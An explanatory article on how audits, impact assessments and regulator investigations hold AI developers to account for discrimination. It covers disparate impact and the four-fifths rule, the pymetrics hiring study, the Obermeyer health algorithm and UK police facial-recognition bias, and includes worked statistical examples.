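# Independent audits, impact assessments and regulator powers over AI developers

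## What are audits, impact assessments and regulator investigations?

Audits, impact assessments and regulator investigations are ways for people outside an artificial intelligence (AI) company to find out what its systems do and hold it to account. In a third-party audit, someone who is neither a system's developer nor its customer examines the system, or the company behind it, against stated criteria. An impact assessment is a written analysis of whom a system could harm and what the company will do about it. The company normally prepares this analysis before the system goes into use. An investigation is conducted by a regulator, a public authority with legal power to demand information, inspect, order changes or impose penalties.

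Audits, impact assessments and regulator investigations have been used longest to examine discrimination by software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or directs police attention. They differ in who does the work, when in a system's life they do it, what access they have, what standard they apply, and what happens if the result is bad.

| | Third-party audit | Impact assessment | Regulator investigation |
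|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | An outside firm or research group, often at the expense of the company it examines | Usually the company's own staff, sometimes with consultants | Officials of a public authority |
| When | Before release, or at intervals during use | Normally before use, with updates as the system changes | Usually after a complaint, a press report or a suspicious pattern in data |
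| Access | Whatever a contract or a law grants | Whatever the company itself holds | Whatever the law allows the authority to compel |
| Standard | A law, a technical standard or the company's own stated policy | A list of questions about harms and remedies, often from a law or template | The law |
| If the result is bad | An adverse report | A changed design, a delay, or a written acceptance of the risk | A settlement, an order, a penalty or a court case |

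An audit that finds problems changes a system only if a law, a contract or a worried customer gives the company a reason to act. An impact assessment comes early, when the design is still easy to change, but the company that wants to go ahead usually writes it. Investigators can compel answers, but they tend to arrive after the system has already been used to make many decisions about people. In practice the mechanisms are also connected, since a law can require an audit and a regulator can demand to read an impact assessment.

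### Where the mechanisms come from

Audits come from finance. Companies that sell shares to the public must let outside accountants check their books, because investors cannot check the books themselves and managers have reasons to make the figures look better than they are. After the Enron accounting scandal, the US Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors.

Impact assessment comes from environmental law. Since 1970 US federal agencies have had to describe the environmental effects of a major project before they approve it. European data-protection law adopted the idea, and since 2018 it has required organisations to assess high-risk uses of personal data in advance.

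Regulator investigations come from the inspection powers of consumer and equality authorities. One example is the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal ban on job discrimination. From 1966 it collected yearly reports from large employers on the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers in each job category. These figures were rarely enough to prove discrimination, but investigators often looked at them first when they opened an inquiry, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). In one case, a waste company allegedly turned away qualified women who applied to drive garbage trucks. Its reports showed one woman among roughly 50 employees over four years, according to WGAU's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026).

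On 8 December 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to end the reports. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that they encourage people to assume that any disparity results from discrimination, and that they push companies towards illegal quotas. The dissenting commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, replied that without them the agency will struggle to tell whether one worker's complaint is part of a wider pattern. Lucas says the agency can still subpoena the data in a particular investigation. The agency therefore keeps its power to inspect, but it loses an easy way of deciding whom to inspect and has to rely more on complaints from people who suspect discrimination.

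### Testing, verifying and auditing

People use the word "audit" loosely. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, uses "third-party assessment" for a range of practices in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines its terms more precisely. Evaluation is any activity, such as testing a model, that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. The audits the paper proposes combine the two and rely on access to information that the company does not publish.

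Suppose a company sells a tool that scores job applications and advertises that age plays no part in the score. A researcher who runs ten thousand sample applications through the tool and compares the scores of older and younger applicants is testing it. A researcher who checks whether the list of input variables includes age is verifying the claim. Either activity alone can mislead. The test may reveal a gap in scores without showing its cause, and the list may omit age but include year of graduation, which is nearly as informative. A variable that stands in for another in this way is called a proxy. An auditor would both test the tool and verify the claim, compare the findings with criteria set in advance, and sign a conclusion that other people can rely on.

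The purpose of the outsider's work also matters. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most capable models, distinguishes outsiders who check a developer's own tests, outsiders who apply their own methods, and outsiders who supply expertise or capacity the developer lacks. Checking can mean re-running a test, which sometimes exposes errors in the original or shows that small changes in a prompt's wording alter the result. It can also mean just reading the test's design, which will miss mistakes that appear only when the test runs. A specialist who only fills a gap in the developer's team may be valuable, but the work is closer to contracting than to auditing, since nobody has checked the developer's claims about itself.

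Brundage and colleagues give two reasons to involve outsiders, even though the developer's staff know the system best: close-knit teams talk themselves out of doubts, and a company racing to release a product has an incentive to narrow its safety review or sign it off early. An outsider with no stake in the release is more believable, though often less well informed. Independence does not make measurement easier, and the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure. Results can also go out of date, because a developer can change a model or the software around it at any time. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. An audit report is therefore of little use unless it gives a date and states exactly which version the auditor examined.

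### Developers and deployers

Much of the difficulty arises because one company usually builds a system and another uses it. Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool sells it to several hundred employers. The vendor is the developer, the organisation that builds an AI model or system (a "provider" in EU law). Each employer is a deployer, an organisation that uses the system on people. Banks and police forces that buy such software are also deployers.

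The vendor knows which variables go into the score, which past applications it used as training data, and what its own tests found before release, but it may never learn who got a job. The employer knows who applied, whom the tool recommended, whom the managers hired, and in some cases the sex and ethnicity of each applicant. It also makes choices that the vendor may not see, such as the score below which nobody reads an application. But it generally cannot say why a given applicant scored badly. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that AI screening can turn down qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain.

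So an auditor hired by the employer may be unable to trace the outcomes it counts to a cause, while one hired by the vendor can study the design but may have no data on outcomes. The same limits apply to an impact assessment by either company and to an investigation by a regulator with power over only one of them.

Brundage and colleagues treat a company as a developer if it trains a model from scratch or significantly extends what an existing model can do, for example by further training. On that reasoning, an employer that substantially retrains a tool on its own records takes on part of the developer's role. A vendor may also build its hiring tool on another company's general-purpose language model. Brundage and colleagues think an audit of the vendor would then be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. The companies at the top of such supply chains are frontier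 developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models. Laws define them by computing power and often by revenue. Brundage and colleagues prefer to use performance, and count a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best.

### Levels of access

With black-box access, an examiner sees only what goes into a model and what comes out. This is enough for some useful experiments, such as submitting a few thousand pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the scores. With white-box access, the examiner also sees the model's internal workings. In a simple scoring formula, these are the weights on each variable, which a person can read off, but in a large neural network they are billions of numbers, and making sense of them is a research problem.

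Some of the most telling evidence is outside the model, in records and in what staff know. Brundage and colleagues include training processes, governance records and staff interviews in their list. For the hiring tool, a black-box test might show that women score lower than men with the same experience. White-box inspection might trace the gap to one variable, and the training records might then show that the vendor had trained the model on files from firms that hired mostly men.

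An employer that buys the tool typically has only black-box access, so it cannot give its auditor anything more. Developers have reasons to limit access. The Frontier Model Forum notes that faithfully re-running a test may require a near-identical version of the model and the exact original prompts, and that sharing them can expose valuable intellectual property. Brundage and colleagues accept that some details should stay confidential, but argue that this is a reason to show them to auditors under strict terms, as companies already do with their accountants.

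### Intentional discrimination and disparate impact

Auditors and investigators who look for discrimination need a definition of it, and American employment law supplies the most influential one. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids job discrimination based on race, colour, sex, national origin or religion. The plainest violation is intentional, as when an employer sets its software to give women lower scores because they are women. Lawyers call this disparate treatment, and proving it requires showing what the employer intended.

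Disparate impact, which requires no such proof, covers a rule or system that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026), a law firm's note, gives the example of a requirement that employees be able to lift 100 pounds. More men than women can meet it, so it is unlawful unless the business really needs it. It may well be lawful for a warehouse that handles 100-pound crates. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in 1971, and Congress wrote them into the statute in 1991. The complainant must first show the disparity. The employer must then show that the requirement is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. An employer that shows this can still lose if it has refused a less harmful alternative that would serve it as well.

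This matters for AI because a model can discriminate without anyone intending it to. If a developer trains it on past decisions that favoured one group, its scores will favour that group too. Burrows adds that the data behind many hiring tools does not sufficiently represent all workers, so the tools can exclude people who would do the job well. A search for intent would often find none in such cases. A bias audit instead compares a system's outcomes or errors across demographic groups.

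### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The basic quantity in a bias audit is the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom a system recommends or accepts. Dividing a group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group gives its impact ratio. If a tool recommends 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the calculation is:

impact ratio for women = (30 ÷ 100) ÷ (50 ÷ 100) = 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60

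Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 warrants scrutiny. The tool in this example would have had to recommend 40 women to reach 0.8. The ratio alone does not settle whether a tool is lawful, since an employer may be able to justify the disparity behind a ratio of 0.60, and a tool with a ratio of 0.85 could still be unlawful. With few applicants, chance alone can push the ratio up or down, so auditors often add statistical tests. The ratio also depends on how an employer uses the tool. An employer that interviews everyone who scores above 60 can get quite a different ratio from one that uses the same software but interviews only those who score above 90.

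The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). It has since lost much of its official standing. A 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). In June 2026 the department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretations, including the guidelines, adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. On 8 December, at the same meeting where it ended workforce reporting, the EEOC rescinded its guidelines on hiring and promotion. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026)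 reports that this included the four-fifths rule. According to the agency's summary of the plan, which the National Law Review quoted before the vote, other agencies could keep applying the guidelines.

The statute has not changed. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), another law firm's note, says that the department's opinion does not have the force of law and that employers can still be liable for disparate impact. Employers therefore still have a reason to calculate their impact ratios, even though the federal agency that did most to popularise the calculation now rejects the threshold. The firm also expects defendants to raise the department's constitutional argument in court.

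## How does a discriminatory design spread before anyone notices?

An impact ratio reveals a disparity only if somebody calculates it, for the right set of decisions, from records of who belongs to which group. Years can pass before anyone does. By then the developer may have sold the system to a hundred or more organisations, each of which rejects people one at a time. A rejected applicant has no other applicants to compare results with, and an overall average can look fair even when the system screens a group out of particular jobs. The people who do find out early usually work at the vendor or at an organisation that depends on the system, and they often have reasons to keep it running.

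### Where the disparity starts

A decision that seemed purely technical at the time can make a system discriminate. The developer chooses a target variable (the quantity the model learns to predict) and training examples (the past cases it learns from). The developer or the deployer also sets a threshold, the score at which a person passes or fails. Any of these choices can put a group at a disadvantage, even if the model never receives anyone's race or sex.

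The best-known case of a badly chosen target comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined commercial software that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses. Industry estimates at the time suggested that such tools scored about 200 million Americans a year. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but nobody records need as a number. The developer instead used insurance claims to train the model to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year.

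Sick people generally cost more to treat, so cost looks like a reasonable proxy for need, but the health system spent about $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attributed this difference largely to poorer access to care. The model reproduced this pattern. Obermeyer and colleagues studied the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital, where the software automatically put forward anyone whose score was in the top 3%. In that top group, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to be put forward, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of the group instead of 17.7%.

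The model also predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so the obvious check of comparing its predictions with actual costs would have shown the developer nothing wrong. The problem appeared only when researchers with access to medical records compared the scores with patients' health. It was fairly easy to fix. When the researchers worked with the developer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, the measured bias fell by 84%.

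Training examples can cause similar trouble. The American company pymetrics sold employers a screening tool in which applicants play up to 16 online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built a model for each client. It used the game results of at least 50 current employees in the job as examples of success and compared them with random profiles from its own database. The employer influenced the model mainly by choosing those employees. If most of them come from one ethnic group, and people in that group tend to play some of the games in a particular way, the model may give higher scores to applicants who play that way, whether or not it has anything to do with the job.

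The pymetrics models scored people between 0 and 1 and by default recommended anyone above 0.5. The choice of threshold can widen or narrow the gap between groups, and it became the main dispute in the British police case described below.

### One vendor, many employers

A flawed screening tool affects applicants wherever the vendor has customers, while a prejudiced manager can harm only the people who apply to one firm. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Hiring has moved partway toward this. Bommasani and colleagues note that in May 2023 more than 60% of the hundred largest US companies used the algorithms of a single vendor, HireVue, as did eight of the ten largest federal agencies.

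A study of hiring software from pymetrics is the first to follow one vendor's real decisions across many employers. Pymetrics supplied the data under an agreement that gave it no power to edit or veto the research. The data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The software recommended 58.2% of applicants for the average position. Employers could still look at the rest, but with about 2,400 applications per position they were unlikely to, so the researchers treat "not recommended" as a rejection.

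The data also show how one vendor can link decisions that seem separate. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, and pymetrics reused the stored results for every application in that period, so one bad session could count against a person for most of a year. Some 42 models served positions at more than one company, which linked 142 pairs of employers. Someone who applied to both employers in a pair got an identical score from each, though they might reasonably have expected two separate chances. Very few applicants were in this position. Much more often, different models assessed the same person, but these models drew on the same games and the vendor had built them in the same way.

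### What a rejected person can see

Applicants in the pymetrics data applied 1.24 times on average, so most received one decision and could not know how others had scored. Even someone rejected by ten employers may not realise that the same vendor was behind all ten refusals. Dutch parents whom the tax authority wrongly accused of childcare-benefit fraud were isolated from one another in much the same way.

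An employer can compare its own applicants, but it cannot tell whether the people it rejects are also being rejected elsewhere. Outside researchers have usually had to either send out fictitious applications and count the replies, which reveals little about the software, or inspect a model, which reveals little about what happens to real applicants.

Only the vendor holds the whole record, and it has little to gain from publishing a bad result. Pymetrics deserves credit for sharing the data. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will make other vendors less willing to do so, and suggest that legislators consider giving researchers a legal right of access. Even though pymetrics cooperated, the results appeared only in June 2026, three and a half years after the last application in the data and seven and a half years after the first.

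### How averages hide a disparity

If one pools all the applications, pymetrics passes the four-fifths rule easily. The software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. For Black applicants the calculation is:

impact ratio = 0.525 ÷ 0.583 = 0.90

Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published an analysis of this kind and found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny. But people apply for particular jobs, and the US guidelines on employee selection applied the ratio to each job separately. Suppose one employer's model recommends 60% of white and 40% of Black applicants, while another's recommends 40% of white and 60% of Black applicants. If each group sends the same number of applications to each employer, the pooled rate is 50% for both groups and the impact ratio is 1.0. Yet the ratio is only 0.67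 for Black applicants at the first employer and for white applicants at the second.

Bommasani and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for each position. They counted a position as showing adverse impact, the usual American term for such a disparity, if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to attribute to chance. They tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race.

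By this test, 10.62% of positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants. These positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black people (39,986 applications), and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. Adverse impact on Asian applicants appeared in 5.32% of positions, which received 14.74% of applications from Asian people. If Black and Asian applicants to all these positions had been recommended at the rate of the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have been recommended.

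Grouping the positions by broad occupation can still hide adverse impact in individual positions. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.809, just above the 0.8 threshold, although about one position in six showed adverse impact. Pooled ratios fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where they were 0.646 for Black applicants and 0.790 for Asian applicants.

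This happened even though pymetrics says it adjusts every model to remove bias before release. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers examined seven models and found that the company had constrained them in this way. One possible explanation, which the study does not confirm or rule out, is that a vendor can adjust a model only on the data it has at the time, and the people who later apply for a particular job may differ from those in the data.

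Missing data make the true extent hard to judge. About 60% of applicants had no race on record, partly because each employer decides whether pymetrics may ask for it. The researchers could therefore test only 772 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants. An employer that does not collect the data cannot tell whether its own positions have this problem. The researchers expect their figures to understate the total, since the count leaves out both individual applicants and whole positions. That is probably right for the number of people affected, but the true percentage of positions with adverse impact could be higher or lower, because nobody knows whether the untested positions are better or worse than the rest.

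The figures also do not show that any employer broke the law, because the researchers had no independent measure of whether the games predict performance at work and could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. Discrimination also occurs in hiring without a common vendor. In an experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) that sent fictitious applications to large US employers, employers discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. The two figures are of the same order of magnitude, though the methods are too different for a close comparison.

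### Rejection from every position

A shared vendor might also cause the same people to fail everywhere, whatever their race. In the pymetrics data, about 10% of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them. Among those who applied to ten, the figure was 4%.

Some people would be that unlucky even if every employer decided independently. To allow for this, Bommasani and colleagues calculated an independence baseline. Suppose an applicant applies to positions 1 to *k*, and position *j* recommends a share *s* of its applicants. If the decisions are independent, the probability of failing everywhere is the product of the rejection rates:

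P(rejected from all *k*) = (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × … × (1 − *s*ₖ)

The software rejected 41.8% of applications on average. At that rate, if decisions were independent, roughly 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four, and fewer than 2 in 10,000 who applied to ten would be rejected from all ten. The researchers calculated a more exact baseline using the actual rejection rate for each position. For every number of applications they examined, the share of people rejected from every position they applied to was higher than this baseline.

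They then applied the same method to the experiment by Kline and colleagues, who had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies between 2019 and 2021. The share of applicants whom every employer rejected was almost exactly what would be expected if the employers had decided independently. Those companies used a mixture of human and automated screening, and probably a variety of vendors. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the extra rejections may be specific to cases where one vendor assesses everyone.

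The contrast is suggestive, but some of the excess in the pymetrics data may reflect real differences between applicants. Kline and colleagues wrote their fictitious applications to be about equally attractive to employers. Real applicants differ in ability, and a weak candidate will often fail at several unrelated firms. The researchers who analyzed the pymetrics data acknowledge that they had no measure of applicant quality. The experiment also covered only entry-level jobs in the United States, while pymetrics assessed people around the world for jobs up to director level.

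The researchers also tested whether people who failed everywhere could have done better by applying elsewhere, which was possible because a pymetrics model always gives the same score for the same game results. They asked the company to run a random sample of applicants through 495 models, and obtained usable results for 939 people. Every one of them passed at least 52 models. Since nobody applies for every job, a more realistic simulation had people apply only for the kinds of jobs that other applicants with overlapping choices had applied for. They then needed 25 applications to reduce the chance of complete rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Even when a model recommended an applicant, a recruiter might not read the application.

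### Does a shared algorithm exclude more people?

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) questions whether monoculture is harmful in itself, arguing that a shared algorithm need not leave more people without work. If there are 100 candidates for 90 jobs, ten people will miss out however the employers choose. If the employers share a ranking, the first hires the top candidate, the second hires the next, and so on. A candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, because stronger candidates drop out of the competition as they find jobs.

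When employers rank candidates separately, a person can come second on every list and get nothing. Hedden and Raghavan give an example with three candidates and two jobs. If the employers share one ranking, there are six possible orders, and a given candidate comes last and gets no job in two of them. If each employer has its own ranking, there are 36 combinations, and the same candidate gets no job in 12. The chance is one in three either way. The shared algorithm changes who goes without a job, but not how many people do.

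The argument also applies to groups. A group can lose out under separate algorithms even if none of them ranks its members at the bottom. Separate algorithms therefore don't always protect minorities, even though a single algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than all 90 are. Hedden and Raghavan show that if we know nothing about the algorithms, a given group is equally likely to be shut out under either arrangement. The shared algorithm is worse if we know that every available algorithm puts some group last, and separate algorithms are riskier if we know that none does.

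Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a loss. The pymetrics study counts lost recommendations, whereas Hedden and Raghavan count lost jobs. Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the pymetrics study, has argued elsewhere that candidates have a real chance only if a human considers their application. Hedden and Raghavan reply that human attention is worth little to someone who does not get the job, and that a screened-out applicant had a chance earlier, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs had one when the season began.

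Their argument is persuasive against the claim that shared software raises unemployment, but it does much less to address discrimination, which is about who misses out. If the applicants a shared model ranks lower are disproportionately Black, it hardly helps them that someone else got the job. Total unemployment also doesn't show how long each person stays out of work, and long unemployment does more damage than a few weeks between jobs.

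Hedden and Raghavan also see an advantage in monoculture, because discrimination should be easier to detect and correct when outcomes depend on one ranking rather than on the interaction of many. The pymetrics study partly supports this, since one company's records allowed researchers to examine 156 employers at once. However, someone must be able to see the records, and whoever finds a disparity must be willing to act on it. The second condition was not met in the case of police face searches in Britain.

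### The Police National Database

UK police forces share intelligence through the Police National Database. Officers who have a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, can compare it with about 19 million custody photographs. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and returns a list of the closest faces. If the police set a threshold, the list includes only faces that score above it. A mistaken match puts the person in the custody photograph at risk, and that person will usually not know it has happened.

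The Home Office, the interior ministry that bought the software, dates the face search to 2013 in its *Summary* (2025). Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, say police have had it since 2014. In 2021 the Home Office upgraded to an algorithm from the company Cognitec. The ministry's own tests the next year found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false matches for women than for men and uneven performance across racial groups.

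In the winter of 2023 the Home Office commissioned a fuller test from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute. The minister Sarah Jones (2026) says in *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, that the laboratory shared its first findings with the Home Office in March 2024. Police chiefs learned of them in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold, and it acknowledges in its documents that this greatly reduced the bias.

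The higher threshold lasted about a month. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The council reversed its decision in October 2024. Ministers first heard of the bias that month, according to Jones.

The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025. That spring the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective face searches and to run one before closing any investigation, as Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported. The Home Office published the laboratory's findings on 4 December 2025. At the Home Office's figure of 25,000 searches a month, forces had by then run roughly 350,000 since the council restored the lower threshold.

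The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law, had known for about a week. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator sooner, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

The Home Office had evidence of uneven performance in 2022 and much stronger evidence in 2024, and the police had a remedy they knew worked. The tests did not stop the police from using the algorithm, because nobody was required to respond to the results by keeping the higher threshold or informing the regulator. The ministry that had bought the algorithm also commissioned the tests and controlled when the public saw them. Police forces that wanted more leads were putting pressure on the council that set the threshold.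 The people harmed by false matches had no say because they did not know the problem existed.

Testing can prompt an organisation to stop using a system that may be discriminatory. Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition, which scans passers-by in real time, after it identified possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

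### Error rates and thresholds

The size of the bias depends heavily on the threshold, so a single figure can mislead. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from acting agencies, and a database of about 180,000 custody images with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. To measure false matches, researchers searched for people who were not in the database and counted how often the software returned a face above the threshold. They also searched for people who were in the database and counted how often the software found them. The table gives the results as percentages of searches.

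| | Threshold 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False matches** | | | | | |
| White | 11.6 | 2.4 | 0.04 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Asian | 43.7 | 18.6 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Black | 51.0 | 23.7 | 5.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| White women | 14.9 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Black women | 71.6 | 38.5 | 9.9 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Black men | 26.8 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Right person found** | | | | | |
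| All groups | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 97.4 | 91.9 |

Most news reports give the rates for a threshold of 0.8. At that setting the software produced false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. The difference between the racial groups is statistically significant, but the exact multiple is unreliable because the rate for white people appears to be based on about one false match in the whole test. At 0.7 the multiple falls to about five, but nearly three quarters of searches for Black women produced a false match, far more than at 0.8. At 0.9 there were no false matches, but the software missed more people who were in the database, and it missed Black people more often than white or Asian people.

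Neither the Home Office nor the police chiefs would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces now use. But the Home Office says that at the operational setting the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. That suggests a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, based on the laboratory's figures.

The test results also give reason to question why the police went back to the lower threshold. In the test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 removed nearly all the false matches and lost fewer than 2% of the correct ones. In police use, the share of searches with a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Police images may be much worse than the test photographs, so that correct matches also score low, or many of the lost leads may have been wrong. It is impossible to tell from these percentages, because they count correct and incorrect matches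 together. To justify the lower threshold properly, the police would need to show how many of the extra leads were right.

The choice of whom to search for also affects who is wrongly matched. Most false matches come from the same demographic group as the person in the picture, so a force that searches mainly for young Black men will get false matches mainly to young Black men. The National Physical Laboratory found that this effect can be larger than the algorithm's. It estimated that if searches followed the mix of people police arrest, about 1% of whom are Black women, Black women would still make up 9% of the faces wrongly ranked first at a threshold of 0.7.

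### What happened in 2026

The government's main defence is that people check the results. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must look at every potential match, and the Home Office describes a match as intelligence that needs corroboration. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to Wilding and Boffey, though nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake. But the elected commissioners who oversee police forces said in a joint statement that the technology had gone into use without adequate safeguards (Preston, Lowe and colleagues, *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*).

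The government asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias had affected anyone. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the *Guardian*'s account of the inspectorate's report, which came out on 11 November 2026. The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly, and that the human check was weaker than the government had suggested. Some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, and some did too little to corroborate a match before acting on it. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch said that police do not log their use of the searches, so a person could become a suspect without learning why.

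The ICO responded more slowly than the publicity might suggest. In March 2026 it said it was still discussing the bias with the Home Office, and that all forces should routinely test for discriminatory outcomes. It also audited five forces' use of facial recognition and made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

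Better software was available for much of this period. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* pointed out that the database used a 2020 version of Cognitec's product, which the company had updated several times since. For a new national face-matching service, the Home Office has chosen an algorithm from another company, Idemia. According to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, the National Physical Laboratory found that, within a certain range of thresholds, this algorithm identified everyone who was in the test database and produced no false matches for any group. Those results also come from a controlled test, and the Cognitec case is a reason to ask what threshold the police will use in practice.

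On 4 November 2026, the government promised new laws and an independent watchdog for police use of facial recognition, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). A week later, the inspectors reported that there was still no comprehensive statutory framework for it, more than a decade after police began to search the database by face.

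## What does a bias audit measure, and what can it miss?

A basic bias audit counts how many people in each group a system accepted. It then tests whether the difference between groups is big enough to matter and too big to be due to chance. The arithmetic is easy. Audits mostly go wrong in which decisions the auditor combines and which people and errors the count leaves out.

### From decisions to a ratio

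The auditor first chooses which decision to examine. For a hiring tool, this could be the software's recommendation, the invitation to interview or the job offer, and the impact ratio can be quite different at each stage. The auditor also has to choose the job, period, software version and passing score, preferably before seeing any results. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, describes the risk that an auditor will otherwise pick the data or model with the most flattering figures.

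Next the auditor chooses which groups to compare, usually from a list in a law, and obtains each applicant's outcome and recorded race or sex. The auditor can then calculate selection rates and impact ratios, and test whether chance could explain a gap between groups. A useful report gives the number of people used to calculate each ratio, and how many the auditor left out because nobody had recorded their group.

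### Testing for chance

Even a tool with no bias will seldom recommend exactly the same share of two groups, just as two people who each toss a coin 20 times will seldom get the same number of heads. Auditors often allow for this with the pooled two-proportion z-test. Call the most-selected group 1 and the group of interest 2, with selection rates *s*₁ and *s*₂ and with *n*₁ and *n*₂ applicants. The auditor first works out *p*, the selection rate for both groups together, and then compares the gap between the groups with the gap that chance would typically produce:

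*p* = (*s*₁*n*₁ + *s*₂*n*₂) ÷ (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

If the tool really selected both groups at the same rate, *z* would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time, so 1.96 is the conventional cut-off. Bommasani and colleagues used it in their pymetrics study.

Suppose a vendor's tool screens applicants for two jobs. For Job 1 it recommends 400 of 800 White applicants and 70 of 200 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70. The tool recommends 470 of the 1,000 applicants overall, so *p* is 0.47:

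*z* = (0.50 − 0.35) ÷ √[0.47 × 0.53 × (1/800 + 1/200)] = 0.15 ÷ 0.0395 ≈ 3.8

A gap of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. For Job 2, the tool recommends 100 of 200 White applicants and 120 of 200 Black applicants. The table shows the results when the auditor combines the two jobs, and when Job 1 has only a tenth as many applicants.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio | *z* |
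|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 400 of 800 (50%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 0.70 | 3.8 |
| Job 2 | 100 of 200 (50%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.83 (for White applicants) | 2.0 |
| Both jobs combined | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 190 of 400 (47.5%) | 0.95 | 0.8 |
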